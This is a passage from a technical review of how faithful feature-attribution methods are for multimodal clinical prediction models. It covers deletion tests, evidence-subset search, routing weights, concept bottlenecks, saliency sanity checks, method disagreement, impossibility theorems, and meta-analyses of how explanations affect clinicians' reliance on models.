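| 15 | 0.734 | 0.799 | 0.585 | 0.632 |

Masking the 15 top-ranked tokens lowered the AUROC by 0.066, while masking 15 random tokens barely changed it, so the top-ranked tokens included words that the model used. But according to the table's caption, this was a text-only model, and only the measurement test used a model that combined text and measurements. The result therefore doesn't show which words matter once the model also has the measurements. The caption also lists admission notes as the text model's training data, but its AUROC of 0.80 matches the paper's result for nursing notes, not the 0.74 for admission notes.

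For the measurements, most of the fall occurred regardless of which time points were deleted. Zeroing 15 random time points caused a fall of 0.198, about four fifths of the 0.245 caused by zeroing the top-ranked ones. Ravichandran and colleagues take the larger falls for measurements than for notes as evidence that the measurements play a crucial role. However, if the time points are hourly, 15 of them make up almost a third of the record, while 15 tokens are only 3% of a note that fills the text encoder's 512-token limit.

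AUROC is also an indirect measure of faithfulness. Lowering every patient's logit by the same amount would leave AUROC unchanged, and deleting words that mislead the model would raise it.

A final-year medical student marked the relevant passages in 200 of the cases. Their overlap with the top-ranked tokens had an F1 score between 0.075 and 0.166. Some of the disagreement came from marking habits, since the student usually marked a condition once and the methods highlighted every mention. In other cases the student marked "no melena" (no sign of intestinal bleeding) and the explanation highlighted only "melena". This is a test of plausibility, so it doesn't contradict the deletion result. However, the researchers didn't run the deletion test on the words of their fused models, only this one.

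Retraining the measurement-only model without height and weight lowered its AUROC slightly and its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) from 0.42 to 0.38. The AUPRC depends more than the AUROC on how well a model identifies the few patients who die. The model may have learned to treat the defaults for missing values, 170 cm and 81 kg, as a sign that nobody had measured the patient.

### A search for a few hours and passages

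In *Tree-of-Evidence*, Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026) searched directly for a small part of the record that reproduces the model's prediction. They used 74,829 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and divided each record's measurements into 24 hourly windows and its radiology text into passages of about three sentences. One network produces a logit from the hourly windows, another produces one from the passages, and the model adds the two. Both networks also receive findings from the latest chest X-ray and electrocardiogram, and the search never removes these findings.

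The search starts with no hours or passages. It tries adding each one, keeps the eight best sets, and repeats this for up to ten steps. It ranks the sets by

score = c + (1 − |p_full − p|) − 0.05 × (number of units)

Here p_full is the probability of death predicted from the full record, and p is the probability predicted from the selected units. The term c is the probability, based on the selected units, of the outcome predicted from the full record. The search stops early if the selected units reach a threshold of 0.9.

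Nnamdi and colleagues compared these sets with the top-ranked units from SHAP and LIME. The fidelity error is the average difference between the prediction from the selected units and the prediction from the full record. Predictions from the full record had an AUROC of 0.806.

| Units kept | Error: Tree-of-Evidence | Error: SHAP | Error: LIME | AUROC: Tree-of-Evidence | AUROC: SHAP | AUROC: LIME |
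|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.123 | 0.229 | 0.783 | 0.764 | 0.564 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.171 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.695 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.126 | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.743 |

The search does best with one unit, matches SHAP at five and falls behind at ten. Its lead at one unit was almost guaranteed, because the second term of the score is one minus the error for that patient, and the search tries all 24 hours and up to 20 passages. SHAP came fairly close without optimising for this test.

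The formula may also help explain why SHAP overtakes the search. Suppose the full record gives a patient an 80% chance of survival. Before the penalty for size, a set of units that also gives 80% scores 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, and a set that gives 95% scores 0.95 + 0.85 = 1.8. The search therefore doesn't favor a set that reproduces the original prediction over one that overstates it.

This comparison with SHAP and LIME measures only sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, the paper compares the search with a simpler method that takes the units that a small selector network scores highest. Removing five units found by the search lowered the model's confidence by 0.111, compared with 0.136 for the selector's top five. The gap is less than twice the variation between training runs, so it only suggests that the set that best reproduces a prediction is not necessarily the one the model depends on most. One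 possible reason is that neighbouring hours contain much the same information.

The results for all three methods are also open to Hase and colleagues' objection about unfamiliar inputs. To keep one hour, the software sets the other 23 to zero, but the prediction networks were trained only on complete records.

### An oedema report that did not move the prediction

Nnamdi and colleagues motivate their search with an example in which a radiology report shows fluid in the patient's lungs, which changes the meaning of a fall in oxygen saturation. Their model adds the two logits, so it can't represent this interaction on the logit scale.

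For one sample patient, the model predicted a probability of death of 0.861 from the full record and 0.840 from eight hours of measurements. When the search added a passage describing alveolar oedema and volume overload, the probability fell to 0.833. The passage makes the explanation more convincing to a clinician, but it did not help to reproduce the prediction. The search had continued because the probability was still below the threshold of 0.9, which even the full record did not reach.

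On MIMIC-IV, the search used up its budget for 30.2% of false positives but only 7.2% of true positives, so Nnamdi and colleagues suggest treating this as a warning sign. But if the model's confidence in the full record is below the 0.9 threshold, the search can stop early only by finding a set of inputs on which the model is more confident than on the full record. Wrong predictions tend to be less confident, so the warning may add little information beyond the predicted probability.

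The radiology reports also contributed little. With five units, the AUROC was 0.559 for reports alone, 0.788 for measurements alone and 0.800 for both. Sadanandan also found that radiology reports contributed little, partly because a third of the stays had none. The experiment therefore mostly tests the choice of hours. It can't show which measurement within an hour mattered, since each window contains all of them.

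Results from other hospitals show why AUROC alone is not enough. On eICU, a database covering 208 American hospitals, five units gave an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.822 for the full record. But the fidelity error was 0.124, three times the error on MIMIC-IV, which means the predicted risk was off by 12 percentage points on average even though the ranking of patients had hardly changed.

### Weights on routes between modalities

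Other researchers build the model so that people can see how it uses each modality. In *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, Hooman, Larson and Wu (2026) trained a network with ten routes on measurements, notes and chest X-rays. Each modality has its own route, six routes update one modality with information from another, and one combines all three. For each patient and diagnosis, the network multiplies every route's output by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers use these weights as the explanation.

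To check them, they disabled every route involving one modality, rescaled the remaining weights and measured the F1 score without retraining.

| Condition | All modalities | Without X-rays | Without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Respiratory conditions (average of 6) | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Metabolic conditions (average of 4) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

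For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes, 40% of the weight went to the route that updates the X-ray with the notes. Removing the X-ray barely changed the prediction, while removing the notes made it much worse. The weight could therefore mislead readers into thinking the X-ray mattered, because it describes the whole route and can't show which modality supplied the useful information. It also doesn't account for the size of the vector it multiplies, a problem it shares with attention weights.

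Hooman and colleagues suspect that the model uses a shortcut, such as particular keywords in the notes. A simpler possibility is that relying on the notes is sensible, because they often say that a patient has had a stroke and a chest X-ray doesn't show one.

Removing either X-rays or notes disables six of the ten routes, so the number of routes doesn't bias the comparison between them. But there was no control that disabled six routes at random, and the network was trained only on patients with all three modalities. When predicting death, it reached an AUROC of 0.76 with measurements alone, 0.74 with measurements and notes, and 0.80 with all three. The fall from 0.76 to 0.74 probably happened because the remaining routes work badly together when the others are switched off, rather than because notes are harmful. This would also inflate some of the falls in the table.

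### An exact modality share

Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) used a simpler model in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*. They trained one model on vital signs and another on notes, then combined their standardised logits in a weighted sum. Each modality's share is the absolute value of its term divided by the sum of both absolute values. These shares require no estimation, so they describe the final weighted sum exactly.

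The median share for notes was 0.37, yet losing the notes lowered the AUPRC by 0.109, slightly more than the 0.092 for losing the vital signs. These results are compatible because a share measures how far a modality moved one patient's score from the average, while the AUPRC measures how accurate the model is across all patients. Part of each loss came from a recalibration step that the system applies when a modality is missing. Without that step, the losses would have been 0.080 for notes and 0.039 for vital signs, which makes the notes look even more useful relative to the vital signs.

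The attribution is exact only down to the level of the two separate models. Bakumenko and colleagues explain those models with integrated gradients. They evaluate accuracy, calibration and the effect of missing modalities, but not whether deleting the highlighted words changes the prediction.

### Corrections to named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named clinical concepts and then makes its final prediction from those alone. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built one to identify acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, in 1,953 patients. A network predicts concepts such as organ-failure scores from the table, and a language model answers yes-or-no questions about the notes, such as whether the patient had pneumonia.

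Users can edit a concept and see the prediction change. Narain and colleagues tested this on patients the model had misclassified, editing the three concepts that had corrected the most errors when edited alone. Entering the true values fixed 18 of 22 missed cases of ARDS, but entering the training-data averages, which contain no information about the patient, fixed 17. For false alarms, the true values fixed 45 of 55 and the averages fixed 10. A successful edit therefore shows that the prediction responds to a concept, but for missed cases it is poor evidence that the concept's original value was wrong. The test also left out correctly classified patients, and the same edits might have made their predictions wrong.

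The concept names can also be misleading. Because the network learns the concepts and the diagnosis together, a value labelled as a kidney score can carry other information about the diagnosis, a problem known as concept leakage. Narain and colleagues argue that the notes reduce leakage, because the mutual information between predictions and correct labels almost tripled. However, one of their text concepts is the language model's overall judgement of whether the patient had ARDS, based on the discharge summary. If the summary includes the diagnosis, this concept would raise the mutual information without making the other concepts more faithful.

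### Measurements cited in a written rationale

*TRIAGE* (2026) tests explanations that a language model writes in support of a predicted risk. For 1,000 patients, the researchers selected sentences from the rationale, used GPT-5.1 to find the measurements those sentences cited, and reran the model without them. As a control, they erased the same number of measurements at random. Agreement with the original predictions fell steadily as more of the cited measurements were erased, but hardly changed with random erasure. It fell below chance once all the cited measurements were erased, which would be expected if the remaining measurements pointed towards the opposite outcome.

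Matching the number of deletions rules out the amount of missing data as the explanation. But the rationales may cite the most abnormal values, which might affect the prediction whether or not the text mentions them. Erasing equally abnormal values that the rationale left out would be a stricter control.

Removing evidence can also show that a prediction does not depend on the implausible parts of its attribution. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes inguinal hernia cases in which an attribution contained implausible interactions between skin findings. Removing the skin findings did not break the final prediction, so the problem was confined to the attribution. For influenza, removing them often improved the ranking of the target diagnosis, which suggests that they had been supporting competing diagnoses. For lupus, where a rash is real evidence, removing them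 could make the result worse.

### What each test removed

| Study | Model | Part removed or replaced | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, text | Notes only | Top-ranked tokens | Random tokens |
| Ravichandran and colleagues, measurements | Fused | Top-ranked time points | Random time points |
| Nnamdi and colleagues | Sum of two logits | All but a few hours and passages | Sets chosen by SHAP, LIME and other rankings |
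| Hooman and colleagues | Ten routes | A whole modality | No random routes |
| Bakumenko and colleagues | Weighted sum of two logits | A whole modality | None |
| Narain and colleagues | Concept bottleneck | Concept values | Average values |
| *TRIAGE* | Language model reading measurements | Cited measurements | Random measurements |

None of these studies compared masking the top-ranked words with masking random words in a network where notes and measurements can interact. Ravichandran and colleagues had such a network, which used gated fusion, and had already computed its word scores to compare them with the student's marks. They could have made the missing comparison by running their deletion test on this network.

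## Known failures of saliency methods

Researchers who work on images usually call attribution methods saliency methods, and they found most of the known failures on photographs and scans. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that some of these failures also apply to table columns and words, but others may not apply.

### Attributions that ignore the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputed the attributions. An attribution that barely changes can't depend on what the original network learned. They randomised the layers cumulatively from output to input, and also one at a time. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its attributions with those of a network trained on the true labels.

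Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided BackProp, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during backpropagation, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. After several blocks of layers had random weights, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the absolute scores ranked the pixels much as before. But the rank correlation for the signed scores fell to about zero. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or its distance from the baseline, neither of which depends on the weights.

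A chart of absolute attribution scores for tabular data can also look sensible when the model has learned nothing. Suppose a linear model takes a patient's standardised lactate of 3 and heart rate of 0.1. With trained weights of 0.5 and 1, gradient times input gives scores of 1.5 and 0.1. With random weights of −0.8 and 0.6, it gives −2.4 and 0.06. Lactate has the larger absolute score both times because this patient's lactate is unusual.

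Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Guided BackProp's failure may be due to the choice of images. If a photograph contains one centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object. They designed tasks where only part of the image matters. In one, each image combined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the correct photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. The evidence consists mainly of example images, but it shows that the method can be sensitive to the model.

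Passing the check also proves little. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly with SSIM, which measures similarity in local image patterns. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise does extremely well in the check when SSIM is used, because two noisy maps have no patterns in common. They also point out that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, a faithful method should give the grass no credit before or after randomisation. Randomising every layer fixes this problem but not the one with noise. In their own tests, which replaced parts of an image with a blurred copy, Guided BackProp did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients. These tests share the biases of deletion tests, so they don't settle which ranking is right.

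In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised a BERT model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. The median cosine similarity between integrated gradients scores before and after randomisation was close to zero, but maps for images kept much of their structural similarity (SSIM). Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that summing a word's scores over its embedding dimensions cancels out the effect of the method's input multiplier. A table column holding a single number has no embedding dimensions to sum, so this cancellation would not occur there.

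However, the comparison used different measures for text and images. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues used rank correlation for both, the correlations fell to around zero. The experiment therefore shows that integrated gradients depended on the weights of this BERT model, but it is weak evidence that text behaves differently from images. The averaged results also cover only ten inputs.

Researchers still used the randomisation check in 2026, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic, but randomises only the last three layers, which leaves it open to Binder and colleagues' objection. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues' paper. It also illustrates why methods that only query the model can pass almost automatically. After one network was fully randomised, its output no longer depended on the image regions,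 so LIME and KernelSHAP returned constant maps, which count as having zero similarity to the originals.

The result of a randomisation test can depend entirely on the measure of similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's attributions before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which would indicate failure, but a rank correlation of −0.163. Their top tenths overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would give. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds a control for a weather model by comparing five randomised copies with each other. For integrated gradients, the trained model's attributions were always less similar to the random copies' attributions than those were to each other. This suggests that the trained model's attributions reflected its training as well as the architecture and the input.

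### Attributions that change when the prediction does not

A model's prediction shouldn't depend on whether a hospital records temperature in Celsius or kelvin, if the developers adjust the model to match. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a test based on this idea. The tester adds a constant to the inputs and changes the first layer's biases to cancel it, so all later calculations and the output stay the same. Any change in the attribution is then a fault of the method.

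Gradient times input can give a feature a different score when its units change, even if the model's output stays the same. Suppose a model's logit is 0.5t − 20, where t is a patient's temperature in Celsius. At 39 °C, the logit is −0.5 and the temperature's score is 19.5. If the developers convert the model to kelvin, the logit becomes 0.5T − 156.575. It is still −0.5 for this patient, but the score is now 156.1. Integrated gradients avoids this problem if the developers convert the baseline too, but not if they use a default baseline of zero in both units.

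Word scores can also fail this test. BERT adds a position embedding to each token's embedding. If developers added the same vector to every token embedding and subtracted it from every position embedding, the model's predictions would stay the same, but scores measured from an all-zero embedding would change. Scores measured from the mask token would not change, because its embedding would shift with the others.

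Small changes to the input are harder to judge. A common measure, called sensitivity, is the largest change in the attributions among nearby inputs that the model assigns to the same class. Based on such tests, researchers have described many attribution methods as fragile. Someone can also deliberately manipulate the attributions while barely affecting the predictions.

Kiourti and colleagues object that a model can respond very differently to inputs that look alike to a person. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06, it misclassified 85%. Because a faithful attribution should change when the model's output changes, they count two inputs as similar only if the model predicts the same class for both and the logit for that class differs by no more than a set amount. A separate network generates such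 inputs, and the robustness score is the average change in their attributions.

To compare the measures, Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a poor model on each of three image datasets, including chest X-rays. On small colour photographs, the older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients as the least robust method for the good model but fourth best for the poor one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both models on every dataset. Kiourti and colleagues take this as evidence that the new measure reflects the method rather than the model. However, a consistent ranking could still be wrong, and in their examples the logit could differ by up to 5. In a yes-or-no model, a difference that large could move the probability of the predicted class from 0.50 to 0.99.

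Two patients with the same logit can need different attributions. The earlier model needs only one report of a raised lactate, so it gives the same logit to a patient whose raised lactate appears only in the table and one whose raised lactate appears only in the note. A faithful method must give all the credit to the table for the first patient and to the note for the second.

A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. Kiourti and colleagues found SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, to be among the most robust methods but the least faithful by their correlation measure. In Kokhlikyan and colleagues' text experiment, integrated gradients was about as stable on a BERT model with nearly all of its layers randomised (sensitivity 0.28) as on the trained model (0.33).

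### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They usually described disagreement as a difference in the top features, their ranking or their signs. All but one said that the raw scores from different methods weren't comparable.

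Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures of agreement, including:

feature agreement = (features in both top-k lists) / k

rank agreement = (features at the same position in both top-k lists) / k

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news articles and one of photographs. On a neural network that assessed criminal defendants using seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. For the news articles, which an LSTM sorted by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored image regions, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of only 0.001 when scoring single pixels.

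Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement gets worse as the number of features grows. This is partly because the agreement expected by chance falls. Two random rankings have an expected rank agreement of 1/7, or 0.14, for seven features and 0.02 for an article of 44 words. Feature agreement for the top five of seven features averages 0.71 by chance and can't fall below 0.6. Comparing a short table with a long text therefore requires a correction for chance, which these measures don't include.

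In the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes near the input, while the other two also account for each feature's distance from its baseline, so the two kinds of score can differ and both be correct.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is right, because the methods satisfy different conditions. But sometimes one of them is wrong. If KernelSHAP and an exact calculation use the same stand-ins for removed features and still give different Shapley values, the KernelSHAP estimate is inaccurate. Checking whether two methods were meant to compute the same quantity therefore helps determine whether their disagreement is a fault.

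In a follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses showed that people either used an arbitrary rule to resolve disagreements between methods, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree on them. This approach changes the model, so it can't help explain one already in use.

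### Questions that complete scores can't answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models, Shapley values and integrated gradients can't reliably show, for example, whether a slightly lower lactate would reduce a patient's predicted risk.

The proof covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. The example below shows why these properties cause trouble. Three models predict risk from lactate alone. The patient's lactate is 4 and the baseline is 1.

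| Lactate | Logit, model A | Logit, model B | Logit, model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 3.5 | −1.33 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 (patient) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4.5 | −0.67 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Score for lactate | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Near the patient's value, the risk rises with lactate in model A, falls in model B and stays flat in model C. Completeness requires the score to be 2 in all three models, because the score depends only on the logits at lactate values of 1 and 4. Linearity extends the example to models that add the effects of other features.

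The theorem shows that no rule for reading the scores can be guaranteed to beat guessing. A rule that always catches at least 80% of the models in which the risk rises may also raise a false alarm for at least 80% of those in which the risk falls. The theorem requires a baseline that includes values outside the range in question and a type of model flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. For linear models, the methods give the right answer.

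This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of simple curves with one random coefficient. Under their assumptions, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of these curves. They then trained ten small networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

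Shapley values and integrated gradients both have the properties that the theorem concerns, and the theorem limits what readers can infer from their scores. For example, a score of 2 correctly describes the difference between the patient and the baseline, but it doesn't answer the clinician's question. Surveys sometimes overstate the theorem, as when Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can have this small set of reasonable properties all at once.

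The theorem assumes continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete features with more than a few values. The presence of a word has only two values, but a similar problem can still arise. For example, the original lactate model and its additive counterpart have the same Shapley values but respond differently when the word is missing.

For specific questions, it is better to query the model directly. To find out whether a model responds to a feature, the software can try n random values within a distance δ of the current one and see whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the output can change by at most L times the change in the input, the chance of detecting a model that does respond is at least

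1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection, and a model that ignores the feature never triggers a false alarm. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A hospital could easily run a model with several lactate values, but the note might then contradict the table.

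*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the Lean proof assistant, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one largely duplicates another. A complete ranking orders every pair of features. Suppose the note always repeats the lactate result, and two equally accurate networks rely on different sources, one mainly on the table and the other mainly on the note. A faithful ranking must differ between the networks, so it cannot be stable, which would require the same ranking for both. Reporting a tie would avoid the contradiction but leave the ranking incomplete. A hospital that needs to explain only the network it uses does not need this kind of stability.

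### Shortcuts nobody was looking for

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but shouldn't affect the decision, such as a watermark that one hospital prints on its X-rays. Developers often hope that attributions will reveal shortcuts they hadn't thought of, but in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, large SHAP or integrated gradients scores hardly helped identify the features to which the networks were most sensitive. However, the experiments tested small changes to ordinary features, so the results may not apply to a large change such as removing a watermark.

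The results for text are better when researchers already know the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues planted tokens that determined the label and found most of them in BERT using the L2 norm of the gradient. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) uses this method to look for patterns across many texts instead of examining explanations one at a time. This seems more promising for finding unknown shortcuts, because a word that looks harmless in one note may be suspicious if it scores highly in hundreds.

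An attribution can also identify the right input without revealing the shortcut. For example, it can assign high importance to a default height without showing that the model treats that value as a sign of a missing measurement. Other shortcuts, such as the length of a note, don't correspond to any particular word.

None of these experiments tested whether people could discover a shortcut they didn't know about. Such a test would require planting a shortcut, hiding it from the people who read the explanations, and counting how many find it.

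### Sixteen methods on brain scans

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) tested 16 attribution methods on networks that distinguish lower-grade from high-grade brain tumours. The modalities are four types of MRI scan (T1, T1C, T2 and FLAIR), not text or tables. The types show different properties of the tissue, so an explanation should identify both the scan type and the part of the image that the network used.

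Researchers measured the importance of each scan type by replacing scans with zeros in every combination and calculating Shapley values from the test accuracy. They compared this ranking with the total positive score in each type's heatmap. They also created synthetic scans in which the tumour's shape always matched the label in T1C and matched it 70% of the time in FLAIR. When the two shapes conflicted, the network's prediction matched the one in T1C. In a third test, they deleted the top-ranked features and compared the loss of accuracy with that from deleting random features.

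| Method | Correlation with true order of scan types | Score on synthetic scans | Deletion result relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided BackProp | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Gradient times input | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Feature ablation | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| GradCAM | Same map for every type | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Higher is better in every column. Many methods ranked the scan types fairly well, but none reached 0.5 on the synthetic scans. Jin and colleagues conclude that no method was faithful enough at the feature level. Which method is best also depends on the test. LIME had the best deletion result of all 16 methods but one of the worst scores on the synthetic scans.

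The synthetic score measures the fraction of each heatmap that lies inside the tumour, weighted by the importance of the scan type. It is less demanding than it seems because only T1C mattered and the heatmaps for the other types had no weight, so a method could wrongly give FLAIR most of the credit without losing any points. It is also harsher than it seems because it counts pixels just outside the tumour as errors, although the network may need them to recognise the tumour's outline.

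Guided BackProp did best on the synthetic scans even though it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' check. The two kinds of synthetic tumour differed in shape, so a method that mostly traces outlines could do well whether or not it reflected what the network computed. GradCAM passed the check but returns the same heatmap for all four scan types, because it uses a layer where the network has already combined them. Neither the check nor the synthetic scans alone would have been enough to choose a method for this network.

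The researchers also used real scans to test whether implausible heatmaps could warn doctors about wrong predictions. For 12 of the 16 methods, plausibility scores differed significantly between right and wrong predictions, but the scores overlapped too much to be useful for judging a single prediction. The six neurosurgeons who rated the heatmaps also agreed very little with each other.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on three kinds of network, using ImageNet photographs and ten medical image datasets. No method was best across all networks and datasets. On a ResNet-50 network, GradCAM's average rank across six measures was 2.67 for photographs but 7.78 for CT scans. SmoothGrad was the best method for eye images on ResNet-50 but came last overall on a vision transformer.

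The average ranks combine six measures, including both faithfulness and stability, so they can hide large differences. On photographs, two methods tied in average rank on the transformer, although one was almost three times as sensitive to small changes as the other. The benchmark covered explanations of correct predictions only, so it doesn't show how the methods behave when a model is wrong. Each input was a single image, so the study can't test how methods divide credit between modalities.

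### Evidence for tables combined with text

| Failure | Evidence from single modalities | Evidence from tables with text |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions ignore the weights | Guided BackProp on images; integrated gradients passed on BERT | None in these studies |
| A constant shift alters the scores | Follows from the formulas | The same formulas apply |
| Small input changes alter the scores | Mostly images | None in these studies |
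| Methods disagree | Tables, text and images | Rank correlation of 0.46 between two maskers on the same serialised models |
| Complete scores don't reveal local behaviour | Proof, plus experiments on tables and images | The proof covers numeric columns if the model is flexible enough |
| Scores miss features that the model responds to | Tables and images | None in these studies |

The figure of 0.46 comes from Burton and Al Moubayed's comparison of SHAP's text masker with their own, and both sets of scores could be correct.

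The randomisation check would be easy to run on a model that combines tables and text. If a late-fusion model adds a text score to a table score, developers can randomise only the text encoder. The word scores should then change, while the column scores on the logit scale should stay exactly the same. If the column scores change too, the method is assigning credit to the wrong modality.

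## Effects of explanations on trust and decisions

Faithfulness tests compare an attribution with the model. To find out whether attributions help people decide, researchers ask operators (the people who act on predictions) to judge cases with and without explanations.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the model's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Overreliance means accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct.

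These measures can give different results. In an invented example, a model advises doctors on 100 patients, and its advice is right for 80 and wrong for 20.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 64 | 70 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 76 | 76 |

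With explanations, the doctors trust the model more and follow its advice more often, but they make no more correct decisions, because they follow six more pieces of right advice and six more pieces of wrong advice. They also become worse at distinguishing right advice from wrong. The share of right advice they follow rises from 80% to 87.5%, while the share of wrong advice they follow rises from 40% to 70%.

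Accuracy can rise even when doctors lose this ability. Doctors who followed all the advice would make 80 correct decisions, more than in either column, without distinguishing right advice from wrong. More trust is therefore not always better. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as enough trust for clinicians to use a model comfortably, but not so much that they defer to it when it is wrong.

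People's reports of how much they rely on a model only partly predict their behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, questionnaire scores for reliance on the AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed its advice, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. The scores correlated more weakly (0.26) with how often people used the AI's explanations, and people who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less.

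Few experiments measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies up to 2025 that measured it through behaviour, and 20 of them recruited people without expertise in the task. Explanations and other interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies and worsened it in five.

### Pooled results on decisions

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured how often people chose correctly in classification tasks. The effect size is the standardised mean difference, which divides the difference in average accuracy between two groups by the spread of individual scores. I² is the percentage of variation between results that isn't due to sampling error.

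| Prediction with explanation, compared with | Participants | Effect size | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means a random person with support does better than a random person without it about 64% of the time. For an effect of 0.09, the figure is about 53%, only slightly above the 50% expected if explanations had no effect. The first row includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so only the second isolates what explanations add.

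Even the pooled effect of 0.09 may be too high, because effects were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. In Haag's comparisons with prediction alone, the effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. The last figure is uncertain because only four of the 33 studies were high-risk. Common problems included not explaining clearly how people were assigned to groups and excluding participants afterwards. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

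The comparison with no support did not show this pattern. The effect was 0.62 in low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns, a difference that chance could explain. Weak studies therefore don't seem to account for the benefit of receiving a prediction with an explanation, but they may account for some of the extra benefit credited to explanations.

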